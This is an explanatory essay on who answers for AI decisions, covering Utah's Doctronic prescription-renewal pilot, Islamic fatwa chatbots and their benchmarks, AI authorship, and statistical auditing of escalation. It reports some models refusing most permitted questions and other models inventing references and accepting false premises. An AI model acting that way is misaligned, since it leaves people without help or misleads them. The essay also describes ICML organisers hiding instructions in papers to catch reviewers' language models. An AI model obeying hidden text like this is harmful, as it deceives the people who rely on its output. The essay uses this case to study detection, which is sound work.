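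The AI may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written, but it may not start a new medicine or change a dose. The agreement lists about 190 medicines, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list includes ibuprofen, which Dr Rao wouldn't approve without knowing about the patient's kidneys, but excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics.

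The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) says that the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. Both need blood tests to be used safely, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out.

### How a patient gets a renewal

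The agreement sets out these steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks that the name is hers and reads the drug and the dose.
3. The system looks her up in Surescripts, a national database of prescription records, in case someone has since changed her prescription.
4. The AI asks what she takes the medicine for, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in her health, and any blood tests she should have had.
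5. If it finds no problem, it approves the renewal, which goes to her pharmacy with a label identifying it as AI-generated.

A renewal costs $4. If the AI can't confirm who the patient is or read the label, it turns her away and gives her an address for technical support.

The system escalates a case to a Utah-licensed doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, or if her answers suggest a complication. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. Unlike the hypothetical clinic, the Utah program has a pharmacist who may catch an error after the AI releases a renewal and before the patient takes anything, and who can send the renewal back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

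### Three stages of review

For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases each quarter.

Press reports describe the stages differently from the signed agreement. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a Politico story, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement's 250 patients, spread over 190 medicines, average little more than one per medicine, so the AI could start renewing some drugs on its own before a doctor had checked its work on them. Reviewing 250 prescriptions per class would take more than 2,000 reviews, since the list has at least nine classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s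 AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the full review in the agreement.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no score the AI must reach before the next stage begins. Under the agreement, the switch to reviewing renewals after their release depends on how many patients have used the service, though the state can demand more safeguards or end the pilot at any time.

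Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in January, although early reports gave the impression that they had stopped. Fortune (2026), for example, described an AI prescribing with "no doctor required". KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that the state relied on the doctors' reviews when it refused to suspend the pilot in the spring. The reviews were still going on in July, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), although the company expected to switch to automatic renewals soon. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare still placed the pilot in its first stage. It isn't clear whether the pilot has moved on since.

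### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that comes to:

| | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor disagreed | Total |
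|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

In the 65 cases, the doctor wanted more information before renewing, such as a laboratory result. The 87 cases were unnecessary escalations. About seven in ten escalations were therefore worth a doctor's time, compared with two in ten at the hypothetical clinic, though renewing prescriptions from a fixed list is a much narrower task than handling a clinic's inbox. If we count all 65 as missed escalations, the system escalated 193 of the 258 cases that needed a doctor, a recall of about 75%.

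Utah can estimate recall only because doctors also read the renewals that the AI would have sent by itself. This is a strength of the first stage, but most of it disappears later. If the AI's performance stays the same, a doctor in the first stage stops the 65 renewals before they reach a pharmacy. In the second stage, all 65 go out and a doctor finds them afterwards. In the third, a random sample of 5–10% would include only three to seven of them. Because the review is monthly, a patient with a 30-day supply may have taken most of it before anyone reviews the renewal.

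In return, doctors would have to decide only 280 cases before release instead of 1,000, and read another 36 to 72 afterwards. This would save a lot of their time in a state that is short of doctors.

Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. But that would also lead it to approve some of the 193 cases that did need a doctor, unless the AI became better at recognizing them. The state office has said it welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't in a hurry to reduce it.

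### Where the 97% comes from

Doctronic says publicly that its AI agrees with doctors 97% of the time, while the state's figure is 91%. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and the 97% includes every recommended renewal that either doctor found appropriate. This implies that the second doctor sided with the AI in about 43 of the 65 objections, leaving about 22.

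Getting a second opinion is reasonable because doctors often disagree, but this procedure can only raise the figure. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, not the 655 that the first had approved. If a second doctor had also objected to 9% of those 655, there would have been 59 more objections. The figure would then be 83% if only renewals approved by both doctors counted.

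Later figures make the AI look less useful than either percentage suggests. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and KUER, a public radio station, published it on 22 October. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter, according to Nonalgorithmic.

The 97% is a share of the renewals that the AI recommended, while the 2,317 are all the requests patients made, so the AI could be right almost every time it recommended a renewal and still not help most of the patients who asked for one. If it still recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it decided, and completed nearly all of those, it decided at most about 830 cases, and the other 1,500 or so must have stopped earlier. Some patients may have asked for a medicine that wasn't on the list, failed the identity check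 or given up, but the published figures don't separate these.

The same data include 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and where both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. That would be about 2% of just under 600 renewals, roughly in line with the 3% not covered by the company's figure.

### What agreement with a doctor can show

High agreement is evidence that the AI usually makes the same decision a doctor would make from the same information. A low figure would have been a good reason to stop.

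The 91% agreement rate is much weaker evidence that the patients are safe, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient's kidneys have started to fail while she is taking a blood pressure drug. A blood test at her usual clinic showed it, but she hasn't understood the result and doesn't mention it. Surescripts records which medicines she has collected but not her test results, so the AI recommends renewal, the doctor agrees, and the case counts towards the 91%. Jaiswal and colleagues made this criticism in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, summarising it as "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

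The state office accepts much of this. Its memorandum lists what a full health record would add, including kidney and liver tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, and a note that a doctor has stopped the drug. The office also concedes that such information matters most for long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or give the patient a free video appointment, but instead recommended that Doctronic offer both and write down why a patient declines. It did so because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude many of them.

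The doctors in the five-month data also worked for Doctronic, and they were judging recommendations the AI had already made. In Biro's experiment, doctors in a similar position missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, so the true number of doubtful renewals could be well above 65. The state has since started an independent review that relies on ten volunteer clinicians.

Doctronic also reports no adverse events. The agreement requires it to tell the state about any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient whose kidneys are slowly getting worse has no symptom to report and may never connect the damage with a renewal. A few hundred renewals are too few to rule out rare but serious harm.

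Still, a doctor can disagree with the AI without the patient being harmed. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the disagreements Doctronic had analysed carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk". Ordinary renewals aren't always careful either, because a busy doctor may approve a queue of them without looking at recent tests. Testing whether the AI is safer than ordinary renewal would mean following its patients and similar patients who renew in the usual way. The agreement does not provide for such a comparison.

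The company's proposal to the state includes an even higher figure, 99.2%, from a study that compared the AI's treatment plans with those of clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases. Both founders were among the study's authors. Urgent care mostly deals with new problems, so the study provides little evidence about decisions to keep someone on the same drug for another 90 days.

### The case for the pilot

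The state office's case for the service starts with the harm people suffer when they run out of medicine. The office cites an estimate linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. Even if he is right, faster renewals won't help people who forget their pills or can't afford them, so the number of deaths a service like this could prevent is unknown. In its early update, the office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about benefits such as round-the-clock access and support for several languages.

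The office's better argument is that Utah already allows renewals on limited information. Pharmacists there can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. But the office admits the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may have known them for years.

Oskowitz has gone much further, calling the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. Nothing in the published data supports that. The company told KUER, more modestly, that it was following the agreed process, with doctors overseeing every prescription in the first stage.

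### The objections

Members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot after it had launched, and on 20 April the board asked the state to suspend it. In a letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, the board argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Its chair, the family doctor Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their medical situation has changed.

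The state replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was checking every renewal. That addresses the worry about immediate danger, but the board is mainly concerned with what happens when doctors stop checking. The state also told KUER that the law didn't require it to consult the board. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

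The board's criticism has had some effect. In May the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It also proposed that the AI ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned surgery, and escalate if any answer is yes. By November the state had dropped two drugs and kept the pilot, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

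The American Medical Association objects to AI making such decisions without a doctor. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in January that this would pose serious risks to patients and clinicians. In the autumn, as Utah approved more pilots, he said that an AI practising medicine alone should have to meet the high standards set for humans, and that he didn't think it could. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, is more open to the idea. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he criticises the state's approach as a flawed model for regulation and wants common standards that an AI must meet before it practises, much as doctors need a licence.

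Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, takes a position between the two sides. In a commentary summarised in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but finds little evidence from before the launch and no plan for an independent evaluation. She also points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for check-ups, so a patient who renews online may miss a blood pressure reading or a cancer screening. The state has addressed part of this criticism by publishing data and starting its own review. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that in October the state announced that outside evaluators would oversee its health pilots.

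Mello considers most of the 190 medicines low-risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She is more worried about *scope creep*, where approval for one limited use quickly leads to much wider ones. Utah has since allowed Legion Health to renew some psychiatric medicines and Nolla Health to write new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs to Doctronic's list once the system has proved safe.

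The newer pilots have some better safeguards. Nolla met with the licensing board before getting approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Two of the other companies need written permission from regulators before they reduce human oversight, even after they reach a certain number of patients.

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could intervene because it regulates medical devices. The states regulate the practice of medicine, which is how Doctronic regards its AI's work. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants the pilot suspended, cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* article arguing that the chatbot should probably count as a device. The FDA told Politico the matter was outside its purview, and by July it had signalled that it didn't plan to act, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives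 wouldn't say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. For now, the main check on the pilot is the state office that set it up.

### Who answers for a renewal

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. But the state office found a statement in the company's terms of service that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also limited any claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise that limit. Liability insurance generally pays what the insured company owes, so if a court enforced these terms, a patient might get very little from the policy.

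The state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. In May, the office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and lift the limit for renewals. In an article published at the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that cap damages and require individual arbitration.

Professional discipline is weaker still. Each renewal carries the name of a licensed prescriber, but Utah has agreed not to discipline her merely for being named, as long as she hasn't dealt directly with the patient or another provider. This is fair to a doctor who had no chance to stop the renewal. The waiver probably wouldn't protect a doctor who carelessly reviewed a renewal before release, because her role went beyond being named. Once renewals go out without a doctor's review, the named prescriber won't have made the decision and won't have to defend it to the licensing authorities.

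The Utah agreement makes Doctronic, as a company, "fully responsible" for monitoring the system. It doesn't name a doctor who must decide, for each medicine, that renewals no longer need a check before release, as Dr Ellis must at the hypothetical clinic.

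## Religious rulings and academic papers

Unlike the doctors in Utah's pilot, religious scholars and academic researchers usually have no state licence to lose. People trust their answers because they know who gave them and how that person trained.

### What a mufti answers for

A *fatwa* is a scholar's answer to a question about Islamic law, and the scholar who gives it is a *mufti*. A fatwa is generally an opinion, not a court judgment, but people may fast, marry or divide an inheritance according to it.

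Muftis base their fatwas on the Qur'an, *hadith* (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did) and the methods of a school of law. Each hadith comes with a chain of the people who passed it on, and scholars grade it partly by how reliable those people were. Ahmad (2026) explains in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* that scholarly authority has rested on these chains, on legal method and on consensus. Someone who doubts a fatwa can ask the mufti which sources it relies on and which school it follows.

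The school of law matters because the same question can have more than one right answer. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet once prayed this way for a ruler. Of the four main Sunni schools, the Hanafi and the Maliki hold that this was a privilege only he had, while the Shafi'i and the Hanbali hold that other Muslims should follow his example. A chatbot that gives one of these answers without naming the school may mislead people who follow a school that holds the other.

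A mufti is accountable for a ruling to the community and to God. Ahmad argues that when a chatbot gives the ruling, responsibility spreads across the developers, the institutions and the people who chose the data, and that the person who asked may have nobody to appeal to. Atif and colleagues add that, in Sunni tradition, a jurist who makes a sincere effort but gets the answer wrong still earns a reward. It is hard to see how that could apply to software.

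*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports that a council of Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of scholars from many countries, holds that qualified scholars must vet what AI produces on religious matters.

### Answers that scholars have already approved

Saudi Arabia's fatwa robot comes close to meeting that demand. Elmahjub and colleagues say it draws only on already verified fatwas and connects the user to a live scholar when a question goes beyond them. Ahmad reports that the robots are inside the Grand Mosque complex in Mecca, offer guidance in several languages and can make video calls to scholars. Dubai's "Virtual Ifta" also began with a fixed set of common questions.

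In such a system, a scholar has approved the text of the answer, but no scholar has checked that it fits the person asking. Suppose a woman writes, "I ate by mistake while I was fasting." If she forgot that she was fasting, most schools hold that her fast still counts. If she thought the sun had already set, most hold that she has to make up the day. The robot could give her an approved fatwa about forgetting when she needed the one about sunset. It should ask what kind of mistake she made, and pass her to a scholar if her answer matches nothing in the collection. It may need a confidence threshold to decide what counts as a match.

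### Systems that compose new answers

General chatbots write a new answer each time. Atif and colleagues tested six models on 120 questions about worship and family matters, in English and Arabic, asking for the position of each of the four Sunni schools. GPT-4o did best, answering 46% of the questions fully correctly in English and 28% in Arabic. The questions were originally in Arabic, so poor translation into Arabic can't explain the gap. Most of GPT-4o's other answers were partly right, and some lost marks only for adding relevant material. GPT-4o also generated the questions and graded the answers, which makes its lead somewhat suspect.

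The researchers then told the three best models to reply "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, and threatened them with jail for mistakes. In a stricter version, they added that the user would go to prison too.

| | English: abstained | English: wrong | Arabic, stricter warning: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 45% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Fanar, a Qatari model | 25% | 48% | 84% |

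This part of the test had only 48 questions per language, so one answer changes a percentage by about two points, but the differences between languages are large. In Arabic, Gemini abstained on 90% of questions under the milder warning too, and got almost none of the rest wrong. A service built on it would send nine in ten questions to a scholar. Many of those referrals would probably be unnecessary, since Gemini was at least partly right on 77% of Arabic questions when it had to answer them all. In English, the stricter warning made Fanar less careful. It abstained on only 4% of questions, and its error rate rose to 54%. Telling a model to be careful is therefore a poor way to decide which questions go to an expert, unless someone has tested the instruction in every language the service uses.

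Elmahjub and colleagues tested newer models on harder material. An expert in Islamic law drew questions from 38 legal texts, written over 1,200 years by jurists of seven Sunni and Shi'i schools. The team turned these questions into 718 test items, which nine models answered without looking anything up. Another AI model graded the answers, and two experts who regraded 140 of them mostly agreed with its grades. The figures below are for models that were given a few worked examples first.

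| | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained | False premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.7% | 21.3% | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 19.2% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 27.5% | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Grok-4 | 61.7% | 27.6% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.2% | 33.8% | 0.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.9% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.8% | 31.7% | 0.1% | 41.2% |
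| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.7% | 59.2% | 1.3% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 57.4% | 0.8% | 72.6% |

"Hallucinated" here covers both wrong answers and partly correct ones with invented details. The first three columns are averages over 13 kinds of task, so five questions that compare schools count as much as 267 about whether a book covers a topic. These averages are a rough guide to how the models rank, but they don't measure how often a real question would get a wrong answer.

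The abstention column matters most for escalation. The best model was fully correct on about two-thirds of the test and almost never abstained, so a service that escalated only when the model abstained would send almost no questions to a scholar.

The last column comes from 51 questions that each contain a mistake. One stated that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asked what happens if only three attend. Two witnesses are normally enough, so a model's answer based on that premise could lead a couple to believe that their valid marriage is void. People who ask a mufti for help often misunderstand the rule in this way, and a good mufti corrects them before answering.

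All nine models explained the reason for a rule better than they listed its exact conditions. GPT-5 scored 78% on reasons and 47% on conditions. This is a problem for anyone without training, because a good explanation makes the whole answer sound learned, but a contract's validity may depend on a single condition.

### Ansari's 140,000 conversations

Ansari is an Islamic assistant built by Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, who report in *Ansari* (2026) that it has had more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages since June 2023. Before answering, a language model searches the Qur'an, hadith collections, an encyclopedia of Islamic law and works of commentary, reads what it finds, and can search again. After ten searches it has to write the best answer it can from what it has gathered. A service with a scholar on call could escalate the question at that point instead.

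The developers' strongest evidence comes from 34 questions whose answers people rated during Ramadan. There were no hallucinations, but zero in 34 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. On the much harder test by Elmahjub and colleagues, Ansari was correct 64.5% of the time and hallucinated in 21.4% of answers, about the same as GPT-5 without search. It did much better on false premises, accepting only two of 51. Searching doesn't help if the right passage isn't in the library or the model misreads it.

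Of 1,914 user comments, 85.5% were positive and 11.8% negative. Kadous and colleagues classed the rest as serious, but they report this group as both 2.7% (about 52 comments) and 28 cases. One serious error was giving the previous year's dates for Ramadan, which users can spot more easily than a wrong ruling.

Kadous and colleagues say that people continuously review flagged cases, but they don't say who those people are or whether they have trained as scholars. This review happens after the answers have been released. With about 290 conversations a day, checking every answer beforehand would take about 48 hours of scholars' time a day if each conversation took ten minutes.

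Ansari's developers publish its instructions, including a rule against declaring one legitimate position definitively correct. Anyone can therefore criticise the policy, but no named person has approved any particular answer. The arrangement is better when an imam uses Ansari to draft a sermon, as some do, because he decides what to keep and has to defend it to his congregation.

### Choosing between the two designs

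| | Approved answers | Newly composed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Questions that scholars have already answered | Almost any question |
| Typical error | A sound fatwa for a different situation | A wrong rule, an invented source or an accepted false premise |
| Who can defend the answer | The scholar or body that approved it | Nobody, unless a scholar reviewed it |

The tests above measured systems that compose answers, so they can't show how often a robot picks the wrong fatwa. I still expect approved answers to be safer for common questions, because scholars can correct a bad entry once for everyone. Their main weakness is coverage. A service can improve coverage by having a scholar turn answers to escalated questions into new entries, each with a name, a school, a date and the circumstances in which it applies.

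The two designs can also work together. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies Qur'an verses word for word from a database, calculates inheritance shares with fixed rules and composes answers to other legal questions. When schools disagree about an inheritance, it shows the alternative divisions side by side. But it must first classify each question, which it did correctly for 90.1% of 700 test questions. A misclassification can send a calculation to the part that composes free text. Abbas and colleagues say the system issues no binding fatwas and doesn't replace qualified scholars. People have used it about 1.9 million times, and some will treat its answers as rulings anyway.

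### Why a chatbot can't be an author

Academic journals faced a similar question when ChatGPT appeared. *Nurse Education in Practice* published an article that listed ChatGPT as a co-author, then removed it in a correction. In early 2023 *Nature* ruled out AI authors, and so did the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the work, help to write or revise it, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. A language model can arguably do some of the first two, but it can't agree to be accountable, declare a conflict of interest, or explain to an investigator years later why the team left a patient out of the analysis.

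The committee tells authors to disclose how they used AI and holds them responsible for whatever it produced. The usual AI-use statement names the tool, gives its purpose and adds that the authors reviewed the text and take full responsibility. This makes clear that the software won't be blamed, but it doesn't show which author checked what. A more useful statement would be "A.K. opened every cited paper and confirmed that it supports our claim", because it would give A.K. a good reason to check the papers.

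### Fabricated references and machine-written reviews

Invented references are the academic equivalent of lawyers' false citations. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 19.9% of the references in its literature reviews. Of the real references, 45.4% contained substantive errors, so an author could have used fewer than half of all the references unchanged.

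Some of these references get through peer review. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 of the 4,841 papers it had scanned from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The organisers replied that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. That is true, but a false reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up.

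Reviewers use AI too. Pangram Labs, which also sells detection software, estimated that AI had written the entire text of 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. Detectors make mistakes, so this figure alone wouldn't justify punishing any particular reviewer.

The organisers of a third conference, ICML 2026, got much stronger evidence by hiding instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. The instructions told any language model that read the file to put certain phrases in its review, and the organisers then searched the reviews for those phrases. They caught 506 reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers connected with them. The penalty works because many reviewers at these conferences also have their own papers under review, but it also hurts co-authors who did nothing wrong.

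In October 2025 the computer science section of the paper repository arXiv stopped taking survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because it was receiving so many written by AI. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence that nobody checked the AI's output, such as invented references. After the ban, those authors may post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted.

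### When the text no longer shows who did the thinking

Before language models, a detailed answer with sources was fairly good evidence that somebody had studied the question. It could still be wrong, but producing it took knowledge and effort.

Ahmad points out that an invented ruling, a weak hadith and a respected but disputed position can all look equally authoritative in a chatbot's religious advice. A mufti would normally say which one he was relying on. Akbar and colleagues compared six AI systems' answers in Australia and the United Kingdom and found that the meaning was mostly the same but the supporting references varied. In such cases, the references may not be the reasons for the answer.

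A reference in a research paper used to be a sign that the author had at least seen the cited work. If that no longer holds, every reader has to check the reference, and an invented source can spread as later papers copy it. Peer reviews may suffer more because reviewers are usually anonymous. An author can't judge them by their name or training, so the text of the review is the only evidence that a colleague has read the paper.

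The best reply is that AI opens scholarship to people who had little access to it, many of whom would otherwise get no help. Ahmad describes how chatbots lower barriers of language, money and institutional access, and compares them with earlier technologies that religious authorities distrusted. The Ottomans resisted the printing press for two centuries, partly because they feared it would introduce errors into the Qur'an. Anyone can use Ansari without an account, and each conversation costs the project about ten cents. Researchers who struggle to write in English can get help that used to require a paid editor.

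This is a strong argument for tools that find, translate and explain sources. It is weaker for rulings, partly because access isn't equal. Every model that Atif and colleagues tested was less accurate in Arabic than in English. In the later test, the freely available models, which a small mosque could run most cheaply, did worse than the commercial ones. A printed book also has an author whom readers can hold to account. Someone far from any scholar can safely use AI to find a verse or read a hadith in her own language. If she needs to know whether her marriage is valid, a video call to a mufti would give her both scholarship and someone who can answer for the ruling.

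## Auditing the arrangement

A mufti or a doctor can defend a single answer if asked, but to find out whether a service's answers are good in general, somebody has to review a sample of them. The hypothetical clinic's figures so far, such as its recall of 60%, were assumptions. A real clinic has to estimate its figures with an audit.

### The audit trail

The *audit trail* is the stored record of the question, the draft, the expert's changes, the sign-off and the model version. It should let an auditor rebuild the case as it looked on the day. For each message, the clinic stores:

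1. the patient's message, with any questions the system asked her and her answers
2. the parts of her record that the system used, as they stood at the time
3. the draft, the model version and the clinic's instructions to the model
4. the confidence score, the threshold in force, and the rule that escalated the draft or let it through
5. the name of the doctor who reviewed it, if anyone did, how long she took, what she opened, what she changed and why
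6. the exact text that the patient received.

The second item protects the doctor as well as the patient. If a kidney test comes back the day after Dr Rao approves ibuprofen, an auditor who looks at the current record will think she ignored it.

The software has to store the same information for replies that no doctor reviewed. If the record starts only when a doctor opens a case, nobody can investigate a missed escalation. Staff should also be unable to change old entries, and should add corrections as new ones.

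Accountants keep part of this record centrally. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) oversees the UK firms that audit company accounts, and its *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) describes how the six largest firms approve their software. They keep one central file with the evidence that a widely used tool works. In guidance published alongside the paper, the FRC says that tools using AI also need documentation in each audit's file. A clinic can do the same by storing the test results for each model version once and putting the version number on every reply.

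These records may be used against the people who keep them. National Law Review's *Alabama’s New AI Ethical Guidance and Its Impact on Legal Departments* (2026) advises legal departments to record the tool, prompt, task and verification behind significant decisions, and warns that prompts and drafts may have to be produced in litigation. But if a clinic kept fewer records to avoid this risk, it couldn't show that Dr Rao had checked a reply.

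### Which drafts to read again

Escalated drafts are the easiest to audit because a doctor has already looked at them. An audit limited to these drafts can estimate precision but not recall, because it leaves out every missed escalation.

Over ten days, the clinic's system writes 10,000 drafts and escalates 1,500. The doctors correct 210 of these and approve the other 1,290. The auditors draw two random samples:

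- 300 of the 8,500 drafts that the system never escalated
- 200 of the 1,290 drafts that the doctors approved.

They should also look at some of the 210 corrected drafts, because a doctor's change can make a reply worse. To keep the arithmetic simple, we will assume that all 210 corrections were needed.

Software should pick the samples across all ten days, since messages on a Monday morning may differ from those on a Friday. The auditors also read every draft that led to a complaint, but leave these out of the calculation because they aren't typical.

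A simple random sample can waste a lot of reading time on routine drafts. If 3,000 of the 8,500 drafts are about parking and opening hours, a sample of 300 would include about 106 of them. The clinic could instead take 30 from that group and 270 from the rest, as long as it multiplies each group's error rate by the total number of drafts in that group and then adds the results.

### Reading without knowing the first decision

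An auditor who knows that Dr Rao approved a draft will probably be inclined to approve it too, and one who knows that the system escalated it will look harder for a fault. So the clinic mixes the 500 drafts and removes the doctor's edits, her name and the confidence score. The auditors see only the message, the record as it stood at the time and the original draft. They shouldn't audit their own decisions, and Dr Ellis shouldn't audit a rule that she approved.

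Sharma and colleagues judged their surgeons' answers in much this way. They had two raters from a different group rate each answer, then averaged the two ratings. A clinic needs a yes or a no rather than an average, so a third doctor should decide when the first two disagree.

The second reader is worth having because wrong drafts are rare, so even a few false alarms can noticeably inflate the count. If a single auditor catches all seven wrong drafts in a sample of 300 but also wrongly faults 1% of the good ones, the count will be about ten. Auditors also miss errors. If they find only 70% of the wrong drafts and correctly identify seven, there were probably about ten.

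### Ten days of drafts

The auditors check 300 of the 8,500 drafts that the system never escalated and find seven wrong, or 2.3%, which suggests about 198 wrong drafts in all. They also check 200 of the 1,290 escalated drafts that doctors approved and find 14 wrong, or 7%, which suggests about 90. Together with the 210 that doctors corrected, that makes about 300 wrong drafts among those escalated.

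precision = 300 / 1,500 = 20%

recall = 300 / (300 + 198) = about 60%

The recall figure is much less certain than it looks, because a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 5% could produce seven wrong drafts in 300. If the rate was 1%, the system missed 85 wrong drafts and its recall was 78%. If it was 5%, the system missed 425 and its recall was 41%. The clinic can say only that recall is between about 40% and 80%.

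It should therefore report every figure with its range:

| Measure | Estimate | Likely range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts among those never escalated | 2.3% | 1% to 5% |
| Escalation recall | 60% | 40% to 80% |
| Escalation precision | 20% | 17% to 24% |
| Wrong escalated drafts that doctors correct | 70% | 60% to 80% |
| Wrong replies that reached patients | 288 | 160 to 500 |

The last row matters most to patients, and the clinic couldn't have estimated it from the doctors' corrections alone, because those would have shown only the 210 errors that the doctors fixed.

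Halving the width of a range takes about four times as many drafts. If the auditors read 1,200 unescalated drafts and found 28 wrong, recall would still lie between about 50% and 70%. With two readers at eight minutes each, that takes 320 hours, more than the 200 hours the doctors spend on all their reviews in those ten days. It is more practical to read 300 a month and combine four months of results, provided that neither the model nor the rule has changed in between.

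### When the auditors find nothing wrong

Suppose the auditors check *n* random drafts and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident, the clinic rules out any *p* that would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

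p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 250 cases with no errors, and 0.3% after 1,000.

Those are also the numbers of patients in the first two stages of Utah's prescription pilot. If the doctors had found no errors in the first stage, the true rate could still have been 12 wrong renewals in every 1,000. They did question some renewals, so the real limit is higher. The limit also applies only to the mix of medicines as a whole. Becker's Hospital Review described a plan to review 250 prescriptions in each class, which would support the 1.2% limit for each class separately.

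A clinic can also use the rule to work out how many error-free reviews it needs before it stops checking. The threshold for review was 0.17% for medication errors that do $20,000 of harm, so the clinic would need about 1,800 reviews without an error. To rule out a harm that happens once in 10,000 replies, it would need 30,000.

All of this assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share *q* of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(nq). Doctors in Biro's experiment caught about a third, and at that rate, finding no errors in a sample of 250 is consistent with an error rate of up to 3.6%.

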